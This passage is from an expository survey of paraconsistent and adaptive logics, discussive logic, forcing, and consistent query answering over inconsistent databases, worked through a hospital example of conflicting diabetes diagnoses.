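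Rodrigues and Coniglio interpret ◦A as "the information about A is reliable", and add two values to Belnap's four. T and F stand for reliable positive and negative information, while T₀ and F₀ stand for the unreliable kinds and replace Belnap's t and f. Belnap's b and n have no reliable versions. The reliability of a compound statement depends on its parts. If T1 has the value T, then "not T1" is F, and the rule "not T1 or D" has the same value as D. D is therefore reliable if the rule is, and only T₀ or b if the rule is not. This lets a doctor see whether a conclusion rests on an established diagnosis but a doubtful rule.

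In their logic, once T1 has been marked and takes the value T, T2 has to be b, because the exclusion rule provides evidence against it and the laboratory's entry provides evidence for it. The hospital can't record T2 as reliably false until someone withdraws the laboratory's entry from the premises.

### Is conflicting evidence a reason to accept both sides?

Lo Guercio and Szmuc (2018), in *Remarks on the epistemic interpretation of paraconsistent logic*, object that a person with conflicting evidence should suspend judgement. They argue that the evidence interpretation commits its supporters to a controversial and very permissive view of what evidence entitles us to believe. Rodrigues and Carnielli, in *On barrio, lo Guercio, and Szmuc on logics of evidence and truth*, responded by clarifying what they mean by evidence. The original paper had already said that an agent can know of evidence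 for a statement without believing the statement. Grandinetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Kleene-inspired sequent system for a minimal logic of evidence and truth*, say more directly that accepting a contradiction as a premise means only being able to reason in its presence, not rationally accepting it.

This answers the objection for knowledge bases. A doctor can suspend judgement about the type of diabetes while a program works out what each report supports. But it is still hard to accept Carnielli and Rodrigues's claim that if one document is evidence for A and another is evidence for ¬A, a folder containing both is evidence for "A and not A". They add that such evidence only indicates that something is wrong and needs fixing. But they define evidence for a statement as reasons to believe it, and the folder gives nobody a reason to believe that a patient both has and doesn't have type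 1 diabetes.

Grandinetti and Rodrigues also provide a simple way to decide what follows in a minimal logic of this kind, FDE with ◦ added. A program starts from the inference being tested and works backwards, replacing compound statements with their parts. It keeps a copy of each statement it takes apart, a trick due to the logician Stephen Kleene, so there is no need to guess how many times a statement will be used. The search always ends with a yes or no answer on whether the inference holds.

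Other work adds degrees of certainty. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) uses possibilistic logic, which ranks statements by how certain they are. Carnielli and Testa describe a version of probability in which the probabilities of A and ¬A can add up to more than 1, and the excess is the probability of the contradiction. If A is consistent, the ordinary rule for updating on evidence applies. Their worked example is unconvincing. They suppose that 10% of athletes often use a drug and 95% don't, so that 5% fall on both sides, and conclude that an athlete who tests positive has a 51.9% chance of being a user. But their figures also imply that 8.3% of athletes fall on both sides and test positive, which is more than the 5% who fall on both sides.

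### Assuming consistency until a conflict appears

Like LP, mbC lacks disjunctive syllogism even where nothing conflicts, so a hospital with 300 undisputed diagnoses might have to mark all of them to recover inferences that classical logic allows without any marks. The Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered adaptive logics, in which the reasoner assumes consistency and gives up the assumption only where the premises conflict. This resembles default reasoning, with consistency as the default.

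An adaptive logic has three components:

- The lower limit logic contains the rules that the reasoner never suspends. Batens often uses CLuN, which is mbC without ◦. It keeps the classical rules for "and", "or" and "if ... then", but all it requires of negation is that at least one of A and ¬A is true.
- The abnormalities are statements that the reasoner assumes to be false until the premises show otherwise. Here they are contradictions, statements of the form "A and not A".
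- The strategy determines which assumptions to give up when the premises imply that at least one of several contradictions holds, but not which one.

Batens (2003), in *Criteria Causing Inconsistencies. General Gluts as Opposed to Negation Gluts*, explains how the proofs work. If B follows from the premises in classical logic, CLuN can derive "either B or one of these contradictions holds", for some list of contradictions. The reasoner may then write down B on the condition that everything on the list is false. From T1 and "not T1 or D", CLuN derives "D, or T1 and not T1", so the reasoner can conclude D on the condition that T1 is not contradictory. A proof for the diabetes example looks like this:

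| Line | Statement | Source | Assumed not contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | clinic | – |
| 2 | not T1 or D | shared rule | – |
| 3 | D | lines 1 and 2 | T1 |
| 4 | T2 | laboratory | – |
| 5 | not T1 or not T2 | shared rule | – |
| 6 | (T1 and not T1) or (T2 and not T2) | lines 1, 4 and 5 | – |
| 7 | not T2 or D | shared rule | – |
| 8 | D | lines 4 and 7 | T2 |

Line 6 shows that at least one of the diagnoses is contradictory, and what the reasoner does next depends on the strategy. The reliability strategy is the oldest and has the simplest proofs, according to *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs*. Under this strategy, the reasoner distrusts every statement that might be responsible, here both T1 and T2. Line 3 relies on T1 and line 8 on T2, so the reasoner withdraws both lines and D is no longer a conclusion.

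Like LPm, the minimal abnormality strategy considers only the least contradictory cases. Here, those are the case where only T1 is contradictory and the case where only T2 is. Line 8 supports D in the first case and line 3 supports it in the second, so the reasoner ends up accepting D. It first withdraws D at line 6, because nothing yet supports D in the case where T1 is contradictory, and then restores it at line 8.

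Both strategies keep O, T1 and T2, because the reasoner never withdraws a premise. Neither lets the reasoner conclude "not T1" or "not T2". As in FDE, a program would answer "yes" to questions about either type, but here it could show line 6 as a warning.

The logic adapts again as people resolve the conflict. Suppose a specialist enters "not T2". Together with the laboratory's entry, this makes T2 contradictory outright, and line 6 no longer gives any reason to suspect T1. Line 3 then stands even under the reliability strategy. Batens designed these logics for people who find that a theory they meant to be consistent isn't, and who need to locate the problem before they can fix it. He doesn't think the logic should determine the solution.

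### Two ways to word the same rule

The choice of lower limit logic also affects the answer. Batens prefers CLuN to LP because LP spreads contradictions from compound statements to their parts. In CLuN, "not (T1 and T2)" can be true without "not T1" or "not T2" being true, so a contradiction in a compound statement need not spread to its parts.

Suppose a clerk had written the exclusion rule as "not (T1 and T2)" instead of "not T1 or not T2". The two wordings are equivalent in classical logic and in LP. In CLuN, the new wording makes only the compound "T1 and T2" contradictory. Neither diagnosis is suspected of being contradictory by itself, so D still follows under both strategies.

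Batens sees this as an advantage, because the logic identifies one problem instead of several. He concedes that a logic like LP may be preferable when people can test only basic statements, though he thinks this is rare. The hospital seems to be such a case, because doctors can test for type 1 and for type 2 but can't test separately for the combination. A method is hard to defend if a patient's diagnosis of diabetes can depend on how a clerk phrased a rule.

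### When is a conclusion final?

Under an adaptive logic, as under LPm, new data can cancel old conclusions. An adaptive reasoner may also withdraw a conclusion when no new data arrive, because it has derived more consequences from the data it already had. In the proof above, even if the hospital had all six statements on file from the start, a doctor who asked about diabetes after line 5 would get a different answer from one who asked after line 6.

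People sometimes withdraw earlier conclusions as they reason, as when an accountant finds a discrepancy late in an audit and goes back to cross out earlier figures. But a doctor using a program that reasons this way needs to know whether it has finished. Batens therefore calls a conclusion "finally derivable" if some proof reaches it and, whenever further reasoning would withdraw it, still further reasoning would restore it. In the diabetes example, a program can check whether a conclusion is finally derivable by listing the possible assignments of truth values. The same method works for any finite set of statements that doesn't use "every" or "some", although the list may be very long.

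In *The Undecidability of Propositional Adaptive Logic*, Horsten and Welch (2007) show that the general problem is much harder. Under the reliability strategy, deciding what is finally derivable can be as hard as deciding whether a computer program halts on all but finitely many inputs. Their result uses infinite sets of premises that a program can recognise, but they show that finite sets are enough in first-order logic. The problem is harder than the ordinary halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. No algorithm is guaranteed to settle on the right answer eventually, even if it can keep revising its guess.

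They thought that minimal abnormality was equally complex, but Verdée (2009) proved in *Adaptive logics using the minimal abnormality strategy are Pi11-complex* that it is more complex. Odintsov and Speranski point out that its set of conclusions may not even be arithmetical, meaning that no formula of arithmetic can define it. Minimal abnormality, the strategy that keeps D, is therefore also harder to compute in general.

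Batens argued that an unfinished proof provides an estimate of the final conclusions, and that this estimate can improve but never gets worse. Horsten and Welch dispute this, because in some proofs the status of a finally derivable statement must change infinitely often. Their result is a serious problem for the claim that adaptive logic describes how people reason. It matters less for a hospital with a fixed list of patients and simple rules, as long as the program finishes its search before reporting an answer.

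Choosing a strategy is a problem even when the computation is easy. In *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms*, Batens (2000) shows that applying different strategies to CLuN reproduces a group of rival methods that reason from consistent parts of the premises. Adopting an adaptive logic therefore doesn't settle which of those methods to use. Batens accepts this, since he thinks that "the true logic is a chimera" and regards a logic as an instrument for a particular purpose.

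In the diabetes example, minimal abnormality gives the same answer about D as an LFI with the premise "◦T1 or ◦T2". Both assume that at least one of the diagnoses is sound. In the LFI, somebody has to enter that assumption, so a doctor who suspects that both departments are wrong can find it and object, whereas with minimal abnormality it is built into the software. The reliability strategy doesn't make the assumption, so it doesn't derive D. A hospital might reasonably use minimal abnormality to decide whom to invite for an eye examination, and reliability to decide whether to approve a risky treatment.

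## How can conflicting statements be kept from being combined?

Adaptive logics and logics of formal inconsistency let a reasoner use any two stored statements together, but limit what follows when the statements conflict. Another approach is to divide the statements into groups and apply classical logic only within each group. A program that never combines the clinic's diagnosis with the laboratory's can't use their conflict to derive "the patient is a stone". But it has to give up adjunction, the rule for inferring "A and B" from A and B separately, at least for statements in different groups.

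### The logic of a discussion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first formal paraconsistent logic kept conflicting statements from being combined. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski presented it in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948) and called it discussive logic. It models a discussion in which each participant is consistent but some contradict each other. A statement holds in the discussion if at least one participant asserts it.

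De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic* quotes Jaśkowski's remark that an "impartial arbiter" might understand each assertion as "it is possible that A". Jaśkowski formalized this in S5, a logic of possibility and necessity. A model of S5 is a collection of possible worlds, and ◇A ("possibly A") is true if A is true in at least one of them. Each world represents the view of one participant in the discussion. A conclusion B follows discussively from A₁, …, Aₙ exactly when ◇B follows in S5 from ◇A₁, …, ◇Aₙ.

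Explosion fails in a model with two worlds where A is true in one and false in the other, and B is false in both. Then ◇A and ◇¬A are true but ◇B is not, so B doesn't follow from A and ¬A. Adjunction fails in the same model because "A and not A" is true in neither world. Mruczek-Nasieniewska, Petrukhin and Shangin (2024) explain this intuitively in *On Paracomplete Versions of Jaśkowski's Discussive Logic*, noting that two people may each put forward a thesis without anybody putting forward both.

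A single statement that contradicts itself still causes explosion. No world makes "T1 and not T1" true, so everything follows from it. This would happen if a clerk typed the whole contradiction into one field, but not if two departments entered "T1" and "not T1" separately.

Suppose all three sources in the diabetes example accept the shared rules. The clinic's view then implies T1, "not T2" and D. The laboratory's view implies T2, "not T1" and D, and the registry's implies O. All of these statements hold in the discussion, but "T1 and T2" does not. Unfortunately, "D and O" doesn't hold either, because the clinic's and laboratory's views may not cover blood groups, and the registry's may not cover diabetes.

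### Why "if" needs a special definition

The result changes if the rules come from a separate participant, such as the hospital's administration. ◇D doesn't follow from ◇T1 and ◇(not T1 or D). T1 may be true and D false in the clinic's world, while both are false in the administration's world. The rule then holds in the administration's world only because T1 is false there, and nobody asserts D.

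Jaśkowski therefore defined a discussive conditional, A →d B, as "if ◇A, then B". Nicolás-Francisco (2022), in *On the Polish "Via Modalization" Approach to Paraconsistency*, reads it as "if some participant asserts A in the discussion, then B". In S5, if ◇A is true in one world, it is true in all of them, including the world of whoever asserted the conditional. B is then true in that world, so B holds in the discussion. If the administration's rule is written this way, the hospital can derive D from it and the clinic's diagnosis.

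In 1949 Jaśkowski added a discussive "and", which means "A, and some participant asserts B". Adjunction holds for this "and", and a contradiction built with it doesn't imply every statement. The arbiter can use it to record that both diagnoses came up without attributing both to one department.

A hospital might consider a single participant's word too little to act on. Mruczek-Nasieniewska and colleagues define a stricter conditional, which applies only if every participant asserts A, and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. In the diabetes example, a rule of this kind about D would never apply, because the registry contains no statement about diabetes, and a missing statement has the same effect as a veto.

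### Consequences of some or all consistent subsets

The clinic and the registry don't disagree about anything, so there is no good reason to stop a program from combining T1 and O. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens 2003) makes a similar point about meetings. If somebody who doesn't contradict you says something you agree with, you don't need to repeat it, so a logic of discussion should consider what compatible groups of participants say together.

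Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, had provided a way to do this. They used maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent parts of the premises to which you can't add any other premise without making them inconsistent. They defined two kinds of consequence:

- A weak consequence follows classically from at least one maximal consistent subset.
- An inevitable consequence follows classically from all of them.

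The six statements in the diabetes example have three maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of the three statements that conflict:

| Statement left out | What follows about the type | Does D follow? | Does O follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | type 2 only | yes | yes |
| T2 | type 1 only | yes | yes |
| not T1 or not T2 | both types | yes | yes |

D, O and "D and O" are therefore inevitable. T1 and T2 are each only weak consequences, and so is the combined statement "T1 and T2", because of the last row. If the hospital protects its rules, it keeps only the first two subsets. Database researchers call the stored facts in each of these subsets a repair. "T1 and T2" is then no longer a weak consequence, and "the patient has exactly one type" becomes inevitable.

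Rescher and Manor thought weak consequences were too broad, because they can contradict each other, and inevitable consequences too narrow. They suggested preferring some of the subsets and accepting whatever follows from all the preferred ones. Protecting the rules is one such preference.

Another approach is to use only the largest consistent subsets. Suppose a specialist adds "not T2" to the diabetes example. The subset that leaves out only T2 has six of the seven statements, while the others have five, so the program concludes that the patient has type 1. This resembles a vote, though not necessarily a fair one. Batens points out that if 98 participants each contradict everyone else, two who are consistent with each other decide the result.

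One could also accept any weak consequence whose negation is not a weak consequence, but Batens shows that statements accepted this way can together imply unrelated ones. If one person asserts p and another asserts "not p", then "p or A" and "not p or A" both qualify for any unrelated A, because neither assertion contradicts either of them. Together they imply A, so a user who combines these two answers from the program can still derive A.

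The safest policy is to reason only from statements that belong to every maximal consistent subset. This keeps O but loses D, because the two departments support D for different reasons.

All these results depend on how people divide their information into statements. Suppose there were no registry and the clinic had entered "type 1 and blood group O" as a single statement. Any subset without that statement would lose the blood group too, so O would no longer be inevitable, although nobody had disputed it. Batens describes an extension that restores O. It assumes that people in a discussion contradict whatever they disagree with, so everyone implicitly accepts any part of a statement that nobody contradicts. This may be reasonable for a faculty meeting, one of his examples, but a laboratory that never tested the patient's blood group has not agreed that it is O.

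### Forcing

The logician Bryson Brown (2024) gives "Don't make things worse" as one motto of Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch's approach to reasoning from inconsistent sets of statements. Each statement in the set {A, not A} is possible, but adjunction, the rule that joins statements with "and", makes the set worse by adding "A and not A", which is impossible. In *The Preservation of Coherence*, Jennings and Schotch regard this as the main failure of classical inference.

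One measure of inconsistency is the level of a set of premises, the smallest number of consistent groups into which you can divide them. A consistent set has level 1 (unless it contains only logical truths), and {p, not p} has level 2. The set containing "p and q", "not p and q" and "p and not q" has level 3, because any two of its members conflict. If a premise contradicts itself, no division works and the set has no finite level.

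Premises of level n "force" a conclusion if, however you divide them into n consistent groups, at least one group classically implies the conclusion. Adding a forced conclusion to the premises never raises their level.

The diabetes example has level 2. The premises force T1, T2 and O, because every stored statement has to be in one group or the other. But they don't force D, as this division shows:

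- Group 1: T1, O, "not T1 or not T2", "not T2 or D".
- Group 2: T2, "not T1 or D".

Neither group implies D. Group 1 contains the rule that leads from type 2 to D, but it also implies that the patient doesn't have type 2, so the rule gives no reason to accept D. Group 2 contains the type 2 diagnosis but not the rule.

A division can also separate another patient's undisputed type 1 diagnosis from the rule that anyone with type 1 has diabetes, so one conflict in the hospital's records blocks the same inference for every patient. Maximal consistent subsets avoid this problem because each contains every undisputed statement.

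Making the rules available in every group solves this problem. *A Certain Version of Preservationism* (Makaś, 2016) defines levels relative to any logic with a few basic properties, so a designer can build the rules into the logic. Only T1, T2 and O then need dividing. T1 and T2 can't be in the same group, so the level is still 2. However the statements are divided, the group containing T1 now implies D, so the premises force D.

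Forcing also allows a weaker form of adjunction. If you put three statements into two groups, two of them must share a group. So at level 2, any three premises A, B and C force

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C).

The corresponding rule at level n needs n + 1 premises. Applying it to T1, T2 and O, with a shared rule that excludes "T1 and T2", gives "O, and either T1 or T2", from which "D and O" follows.

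Makaś objects to such conclusions because they can depend on contradictory premises in different divisions. Here the clinic supports "D and O" when O is grouped with T1, and the laboratory supports it when O is grouped with T2. He proposes requiring the same premises to support the conclusion in every division. D then still follows, because T1 is always in some group, but "D and O" does not. This seems too strict for a hospital, since the patient has diabetes and blood group O whichever department is right.

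If the hospital shares or protects its rules throughout, the methods give these answers:

| Method | T1 | D | D and O | T1 and O | T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussive logic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Some maximal consistent subset | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Forcing | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| All maximal consistent subsets | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Every method that accepts T1 also accepts T2, "not T1" and "not T2", so a doctor who asks about one type at a time would get contradictory answers. Only the last method gives answers that a doctor can safely combine.

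### Passing selected conclusions between groups

Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, let a limited amount of information pass between groups, which they call chunks. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the information into consistent chunks, and specify which statements may pass from each chunk to each of the others.
2. Within each chunk, derive whatever follows classically.
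3. Pass on the permitted statements and derive whatever follows from the enlarged chunks. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Read the conclusions from one designated chunk.

Their main example is the early calculus, which treated an infinitesimal quantity dx as nonzero at one step and as zero at another. To find the derivative of x², the first chunk assumes that dx is not zero, which permits division by dx:

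((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = (2x·dx + dx²) / dx = 2x + dx.

The result that the derivative is 2x + dx passes to a second chunk, but the assumption that dx is not zero does not. The second chunk assumes that dx = 0, which gives the correct derivative, 2x.

The choice of which statements may pass from one chunk to another is critical. The first chunk also implies that dx × (1/dx) = 1. If that equation reached the second chunk, where dx is zero, it would give 0 = 1, and the second chunk would imply every statement. Brown and Priest prove some results about when the chunks remain consistent.

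Bohr's theory of the atom has a similar structure. It held that an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists used both without drawing arbitrary conclusions about electrons. Mortensen, Priest and Benham apply the method to Dirac's delta function, which physicists used before Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions made it rigorous. Schwartz's theory is apparently consistent but much more complicated, which is a decent argument for knowing how to reason with the inconsistent version.

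In these cases, though, logicians already know the right answer, such as that the derivative of x² is 2x, so they can set the permissions to allow whatever is needed to reach it. A hospital can't set permissions this way because it doesn't know the right diagnosis in advance.

Still, the method suits the diabetes example. Suppose each department has a chunk with its own entry and the rules, and a fourth chunk produces the doctor's report. If only D and O may pass into the report, it contains "D and O" and nothing about the disputed types. (Bridge rules between separate knowledge bases work similarly.) But permissions that are safe today may fail later. If the laboratory found that the patient didn't have diabetes, and both D and "not D" were allowed to pass, the report would imply every statement. Allowing only D to pass would keep the report consistent but leave out the laboratory's finding.

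### Beliefs that never meet

David Lewis thought that people deal with many of their own inconsistencies by keeping the conflicting beliefs apart. In *Logic For Equivocators*, he recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true. He says that he never believed all three together. One fragment of his beliefs contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were roughly parallel. He used different fragments in different situations.

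On this account, a statement is true according to someone's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment of them. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment obeys classical logic in full. Inferences from a single premise are then always safe, because they can't mix fragments. Inferences from two or more premises are safe only if the premises come from the same fragment. Disjunctive syllogism can therefore fail, but so can adjunction, even though nobody considers adjunction an irrelevant inference.

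Lewis used this to criticise the four-valued approach as an account of inconsistent information. In Belnap's tables, if A is "both", then "A and not A" is also "both" and therefore acceptable. But if the clinic's record implies T1 and the laboratory's implies "not T1", neither record implies "T1 and not T1". The step from "A and not A" to B then doesn't need to be blocked, because no fragment contains "A and not A".

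Lewis also considered counting a statement as true only if it is true according to every fragment. Answers can then be combined safely, but some explicitly recorded statements may no longer count as true. He doubted that any useful and intuitive account could keep every recorded statement, avoid explosion and preserve the usual rules for "and" and "or". The choice between weak and inevitable consequences involves the same trade-off. The weak consequences include both diagnoses, but a doctor can't combine them. The inevitable consequences can all be combined, but they include neither diagnosis.

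### When the words are ambiguous

Some apparent contradictions come from ambiguity. Suppose "Ann is at the bank or at home" is true because Ann is beside the river, and "Ann is not at the bank" is true because she is not at a financial bank. Disjunctive syllogism then leads to the false conclusion that Ann is at home. We teach students to sort out the meanings first, but Lewis imagines a pessimist who thinks ambiguity is too widespread for this to work.

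For the pessimist, Lewis suggests Priest's LP, reading "both" as "true on some ways of resolving the ambiguity and false on others". If each premise of a valid LP inference is true on some reading, the conclusion is also true on some reading. Disjunctive syllogism fails, as it should in Ann's case. But adjunction holds, because a word can change its meaning within a sentence, as in Lewis's "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank".

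Jaśkowski had also proposed discussive logic for ambiguous statements. His version lets a word change its meaning between statements but not within one. Lewis objected that someone who can't tell the meanings apart can't check whether a premise meets this condition.

The right restriction therefore depends on why the statements conflict. If two departments disagree about a patient, blocking adjunction makes sense because neither department believes both statements. If they use "type 1" to mean different things, combining their statements may be harmless, but it is a mistake to treat one department's "type 1" as the opposite of the other's "not type 1". Asking the departments what they mean would be better still.

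### Who draws the boundaries?

The main objection to keeping statements in separate groups is that useful conclusions often need premises from several groups. Suppose a medicine is dangerous for anyone who has both diabetes and kidney disease, and one clinic has recorded a patient's diabetes while another has recorded the same patient's kidney disease. The records don't conflict, but a program that reasons only within each clinic's records will never warn that the medicine is dangerous for this patient.

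With Jaśkowski's conditional, the hospital can avoid this by writing the rule as "if somebody asserts diabetes, then if somebody asserts kidney disease, the medicine is dangerous". But a rule of the same form could combine the two conflicting diagnoses, so whoever writes it has to know in advance which combinations make sense. Maximal consistent subsets work better here. The kidney disease is compatible with either type of diabetes, so the warning follows from every subset, provided the hospital keeps its rules in all of them.

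These logics also give little guidance on where to draw the boundaries. Dividing statements by source is a natural choice, but if the clinic contradicts itself, its group implies everything. Putting each statement in a separate group prevents that but rules out every inference that needs two premises. With maximal consistent subsets, nobody has to draw the boundaries, but there can be a huge number of subsets. If the rules are protected, ten patients with conflicting diagnoses produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and 300 produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A program can avoid listing them all by treating each patient separately, but only if no rule connects the patients.

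Keeping statements apart can also hide mistakes. Lewis corrected his beliefs about Princeton only when the fragments came together. He then concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest. A program that never uses T1 and T2 together can answer questions about the patient for years without detecting that one department is wrong. A designer who adopts one of these logics should add a separate check that combines statements across the boundaries, reports any conflict to a person, and adds none of its other conclusions to the knowledge base.

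## Which answers can be trusted when stored facts conflict?

A hospital that knows its records conflict may still have to answer questions before anyone finds out which entry is wrong. It could run a data-cleaning program that edits the records until they no longer conflict. In *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS*, Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2022) warn that such programs often settle conflicts by rules of thumb, so they may keep wrong facts or remove true ones.

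In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed leaving the data unchanged and being more selective about answers. Their approach, consistent query answering, relies on repairs, the maximal sets of stored facts that are consistent with the fixed rules. The diabetes example has two repairs, {T1, O} and {T2, O}. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* restates the 1999 definition, under which an answer is consistent if it is an answer in every repair. The hospital can therefore keep both diagnoses on file without choosing between the repairs.

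The program doesn't always have to build the repairs either. If a doctor asks which patients have type 1 diabetes, the program can search the original, inconsistent database for patients who have a type 1 entry and no type 2 entry. This finds exactly the patients who have type 1 in every repair. *A Chase-based Approach to Consistent Answers of Analytic Queries in Star Schemas* (2025) describes research on which questions a program can rewrite this way as ordinary database queries when the only constraints are keys, such as "each patient has one diagnosis".

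For a total, the consistent answer is a range that covers its value in every repair. If 100 patients have an undisputed type 1 diagnosis and another 30 have entries for both types, the number of patients with type 1 is between 100 and 130.

### Four standards for accepting an answer

An ontology is a set of rules about classes of things and the relations between them. Researchers who query data through ontologies have several definitions of an acceptable answer, which they call semantics:

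- AR accepts whatever follows from every repair.
- IAR keeps only the stored facts that all the repairs share, and accepts whatever follows from those.
- ICR first adds to each repair all the facts that follow from it. It then keeps the facts that all these enlarged repairs share, and accepts whatever follows from those.
- Brave semantics accepts whatever follows from at least one repair.

The "I" in IAR and ICR stands for "intersection", and the "C" in ICR stands for "closed", meaning that each repair includes its consequences. AR semantics gives Rescher and Manor's inevitable consequences, and brave semantics gives their weak consequences, except that rules cannot be removed to resolve a conflict.

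In the diabetes example, the repairs share only O, so IAR returns O and nothing about diabetes. ICR first adds each repair's consequences, giving {T1, D, O} and {T2, D, O}, so it returns D and O. ICR and AR differ when the doctor asks whether the patient has *some* type of diabetes on record. Each repair contains a type, but not the same one, so AR returns yes and ICR does not.

| Does the patient have... | IAR | ICR | AR | Brave |
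|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood group O? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| diabetes? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| some recorded type? | – | – | yes | yes |
| type 1? | – | – | – | yes |
| type 2? | – | – | – | yes |
| both types? | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the program doesn't return the answer, not that it denies it.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux describe IAR answers as the most reliable, AR answers as plausible and brave answers as possible. IAR therefore suits cautious decisions, such as choosing which blood to give a patient. Brave semantics suits exploratory searches, such as a researcher's first list of people who might have type 1, which somebody will check afterwards.

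But the safer semantics depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose one department recorded a penicillin allergy and another recorded that there is none. IAR doesn't return the allergy, because the two records conflict. A pharmacist who therefore dispensed penicillin could kill the patient. The pharmacist should use brave semantics to look for allergies and IAR to look for evidence that the drug is safe.

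Even an IAR answer is reliable only in the sense that no stored facts conflict with the facts that support it. O rests on a single registry entry, and if a clerk mistyped that entry, all four semantics return the mistake. A hospital that stopped consulting its laboratory could get more IAR answers, because it would have fewer conflicts.

### Why IAR is cheap and AR is not

If 30 patients each have two conflicting diagnoses, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 repairs, but IAR answers can be computed without listing them. A fact that conflicts with nothing is in every repair, because a consistent set without it could be enlarged and so wouldn't be a repair. A fact that conflicts with another is missing from at least one repair, because some repair contains the other fact. So the program finds the conflicting pairs, sets aside the 60 disputed diagnoses, and applies ordinary reasoning to the remaining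 facts.

Brave semantics has a similar shortcut. The program can stop once it finds a consistent group of facts that gives the answer, since any consistent group is part of some repair.

For AR, the program has to rule out any repair in which the answer fails. In the diabetes example, a repair without D would have to leave out T1. It could do that by including T2, but T2 also implies D, so no such repair exists. In a large knowledge base, excluding one set of facts that supports an answer may bring back another, and the program may have to try a huge number of combinations. These connections make the problem difficult, not the number of repairs.

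Most complexity results concern DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages that includes the basis of OWL 2 QL, a standard for querying large datasets. According to *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026), every conflict in DL-Lite involves two facts. If the rules and the question stay fixed while the data grow, IAR and brave answers take polynomial time to compute. AR is coNP-complete, so one repair is enough to refute a wrong "yes", but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. ICR gives the same answers as AR to questions about a single fact, so these questions are no easier under ICR.

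The shortcut for IAR also depends on the kind of rules. In an example from *Inconsistent Databases and Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks* (Mahmood, Virtema and colleagues, 2026), employees must work where their department is located, and every department must have at least one employee. The human resources department has no employees on file, so no repair can contain its entry, even though that entry conflicts with no other. A repair that removes an employee may also have to remove that employee's department. Checking whether a fact is in every repair takes polynomial time when the rules only forbid combinations of facts, but Mahmood and colleagues prove that it becomes much harder when there are also rules that require facts to be present.

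### Preferring some facts to others

Repairs treat all facts equally, but a hospital often has reason to trust one entry more than another. If it prefers T1 to T2, the best repair is {T1, O}. All four semantics then return T1, D and O, and even brave semantics no longer returns T2.

With longer chains of conflicts, it is less obvious what "best" means. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2026), in *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data*, compare three definitions that Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski introduced in 2012. Each starts from a list of preferences between conflicting facts, which must not contain a cycle:

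- A repair is Pareto-optimal if no other consistent set improves on it by adding one fact that beats everything the change removes.
- A repair is globally optimal if no other consistent set improves on it in such a way that every removed fact loses to some added fact. Different added facts may beat different removed ones.
- A repair is completion-optimal if there is some way to settle all the remaining preferences, without creating a cycle, that makes it globally optimal.

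Suppose four entries form a ring of conflicts: p conflicts with q, q with r, r with s, and s with p. The repairs are {p, r} and {q, s}. If the hospital prefers p to q and r to s, replacing {q, s} with {p, r} looks like an improvement, and {q, s} is not globally optimal. It is still Pareto-optimal because neither p nor r is preferred to both q and s. It is not completion-optimal because that would require preferring q to r and s to p, which would create a cycle of preferences.

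The three definitions agree if the preferences come from giving each fact a score. Otherwise, the choice affects both the answers and the difficulty of finding them. For DL-Lite, with the rules and the question fixed, the results are:

| | All repairs | Pareto- or completion-optimal | Globally optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| IAR | polynomial | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
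| AR | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The classes in the last column involve one hard search inside another, because the program has to search for a repair and, for each candidate, search again for something that improves on it. Preferences also remove the shortcuts for IAR and brave semantics, because a consistent group of facts may not belong to any of the best repairs.

### Where do the preferences come from?

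Nobody is going to enter a preference by hand for every pair of conflicting facts in a large database. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts*, let users write general rules instead. A rule can refer to the facts themselves or to information about them, such as their dates and sources. Typical rules are:

- prefer the fact with the later date;
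- prefer the fact from the more reliable source;
- prefer "full professor" to "associate professor" for the same person, because universities promote people from one to the other.

The program applies a preference only when the two facts conflict.

Sensible rules can contradict each other. If the clinic is more reliable but the laboratory reported later, the reliability rule favors the clinic's diagnosis and the date rule favors the laboratory's, which creates a cycle. Users can therefore rank the rules. If reliability ranks above date, T1 is preferred. If the two rules have equal rank, the program drops both preferences, and the hospital again has two repairs.

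Bienvenu and colleagues compare several ways to remove larger cycles. "Going up" adds the preferences one rank at a time, starting with the most important, and stops before the first rank that would create a cycle. "Going down" begins with all the preferences and removes those on cycles, starting with the least important rank. A single cycle in the top rank makes going up discard every preference. In a test that gave all the rules equal rank, the rules produced 5,633 preferences. Going up kept none of them, while going down kept 1,510. Going down was also much faster in most tests.

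It would be useful to warn users in advance when their rules could produce a cycle. No algorithm can always detect this for the full rule language, but one can for simpler rules without "not" and constraints that involve only two facts at a time.

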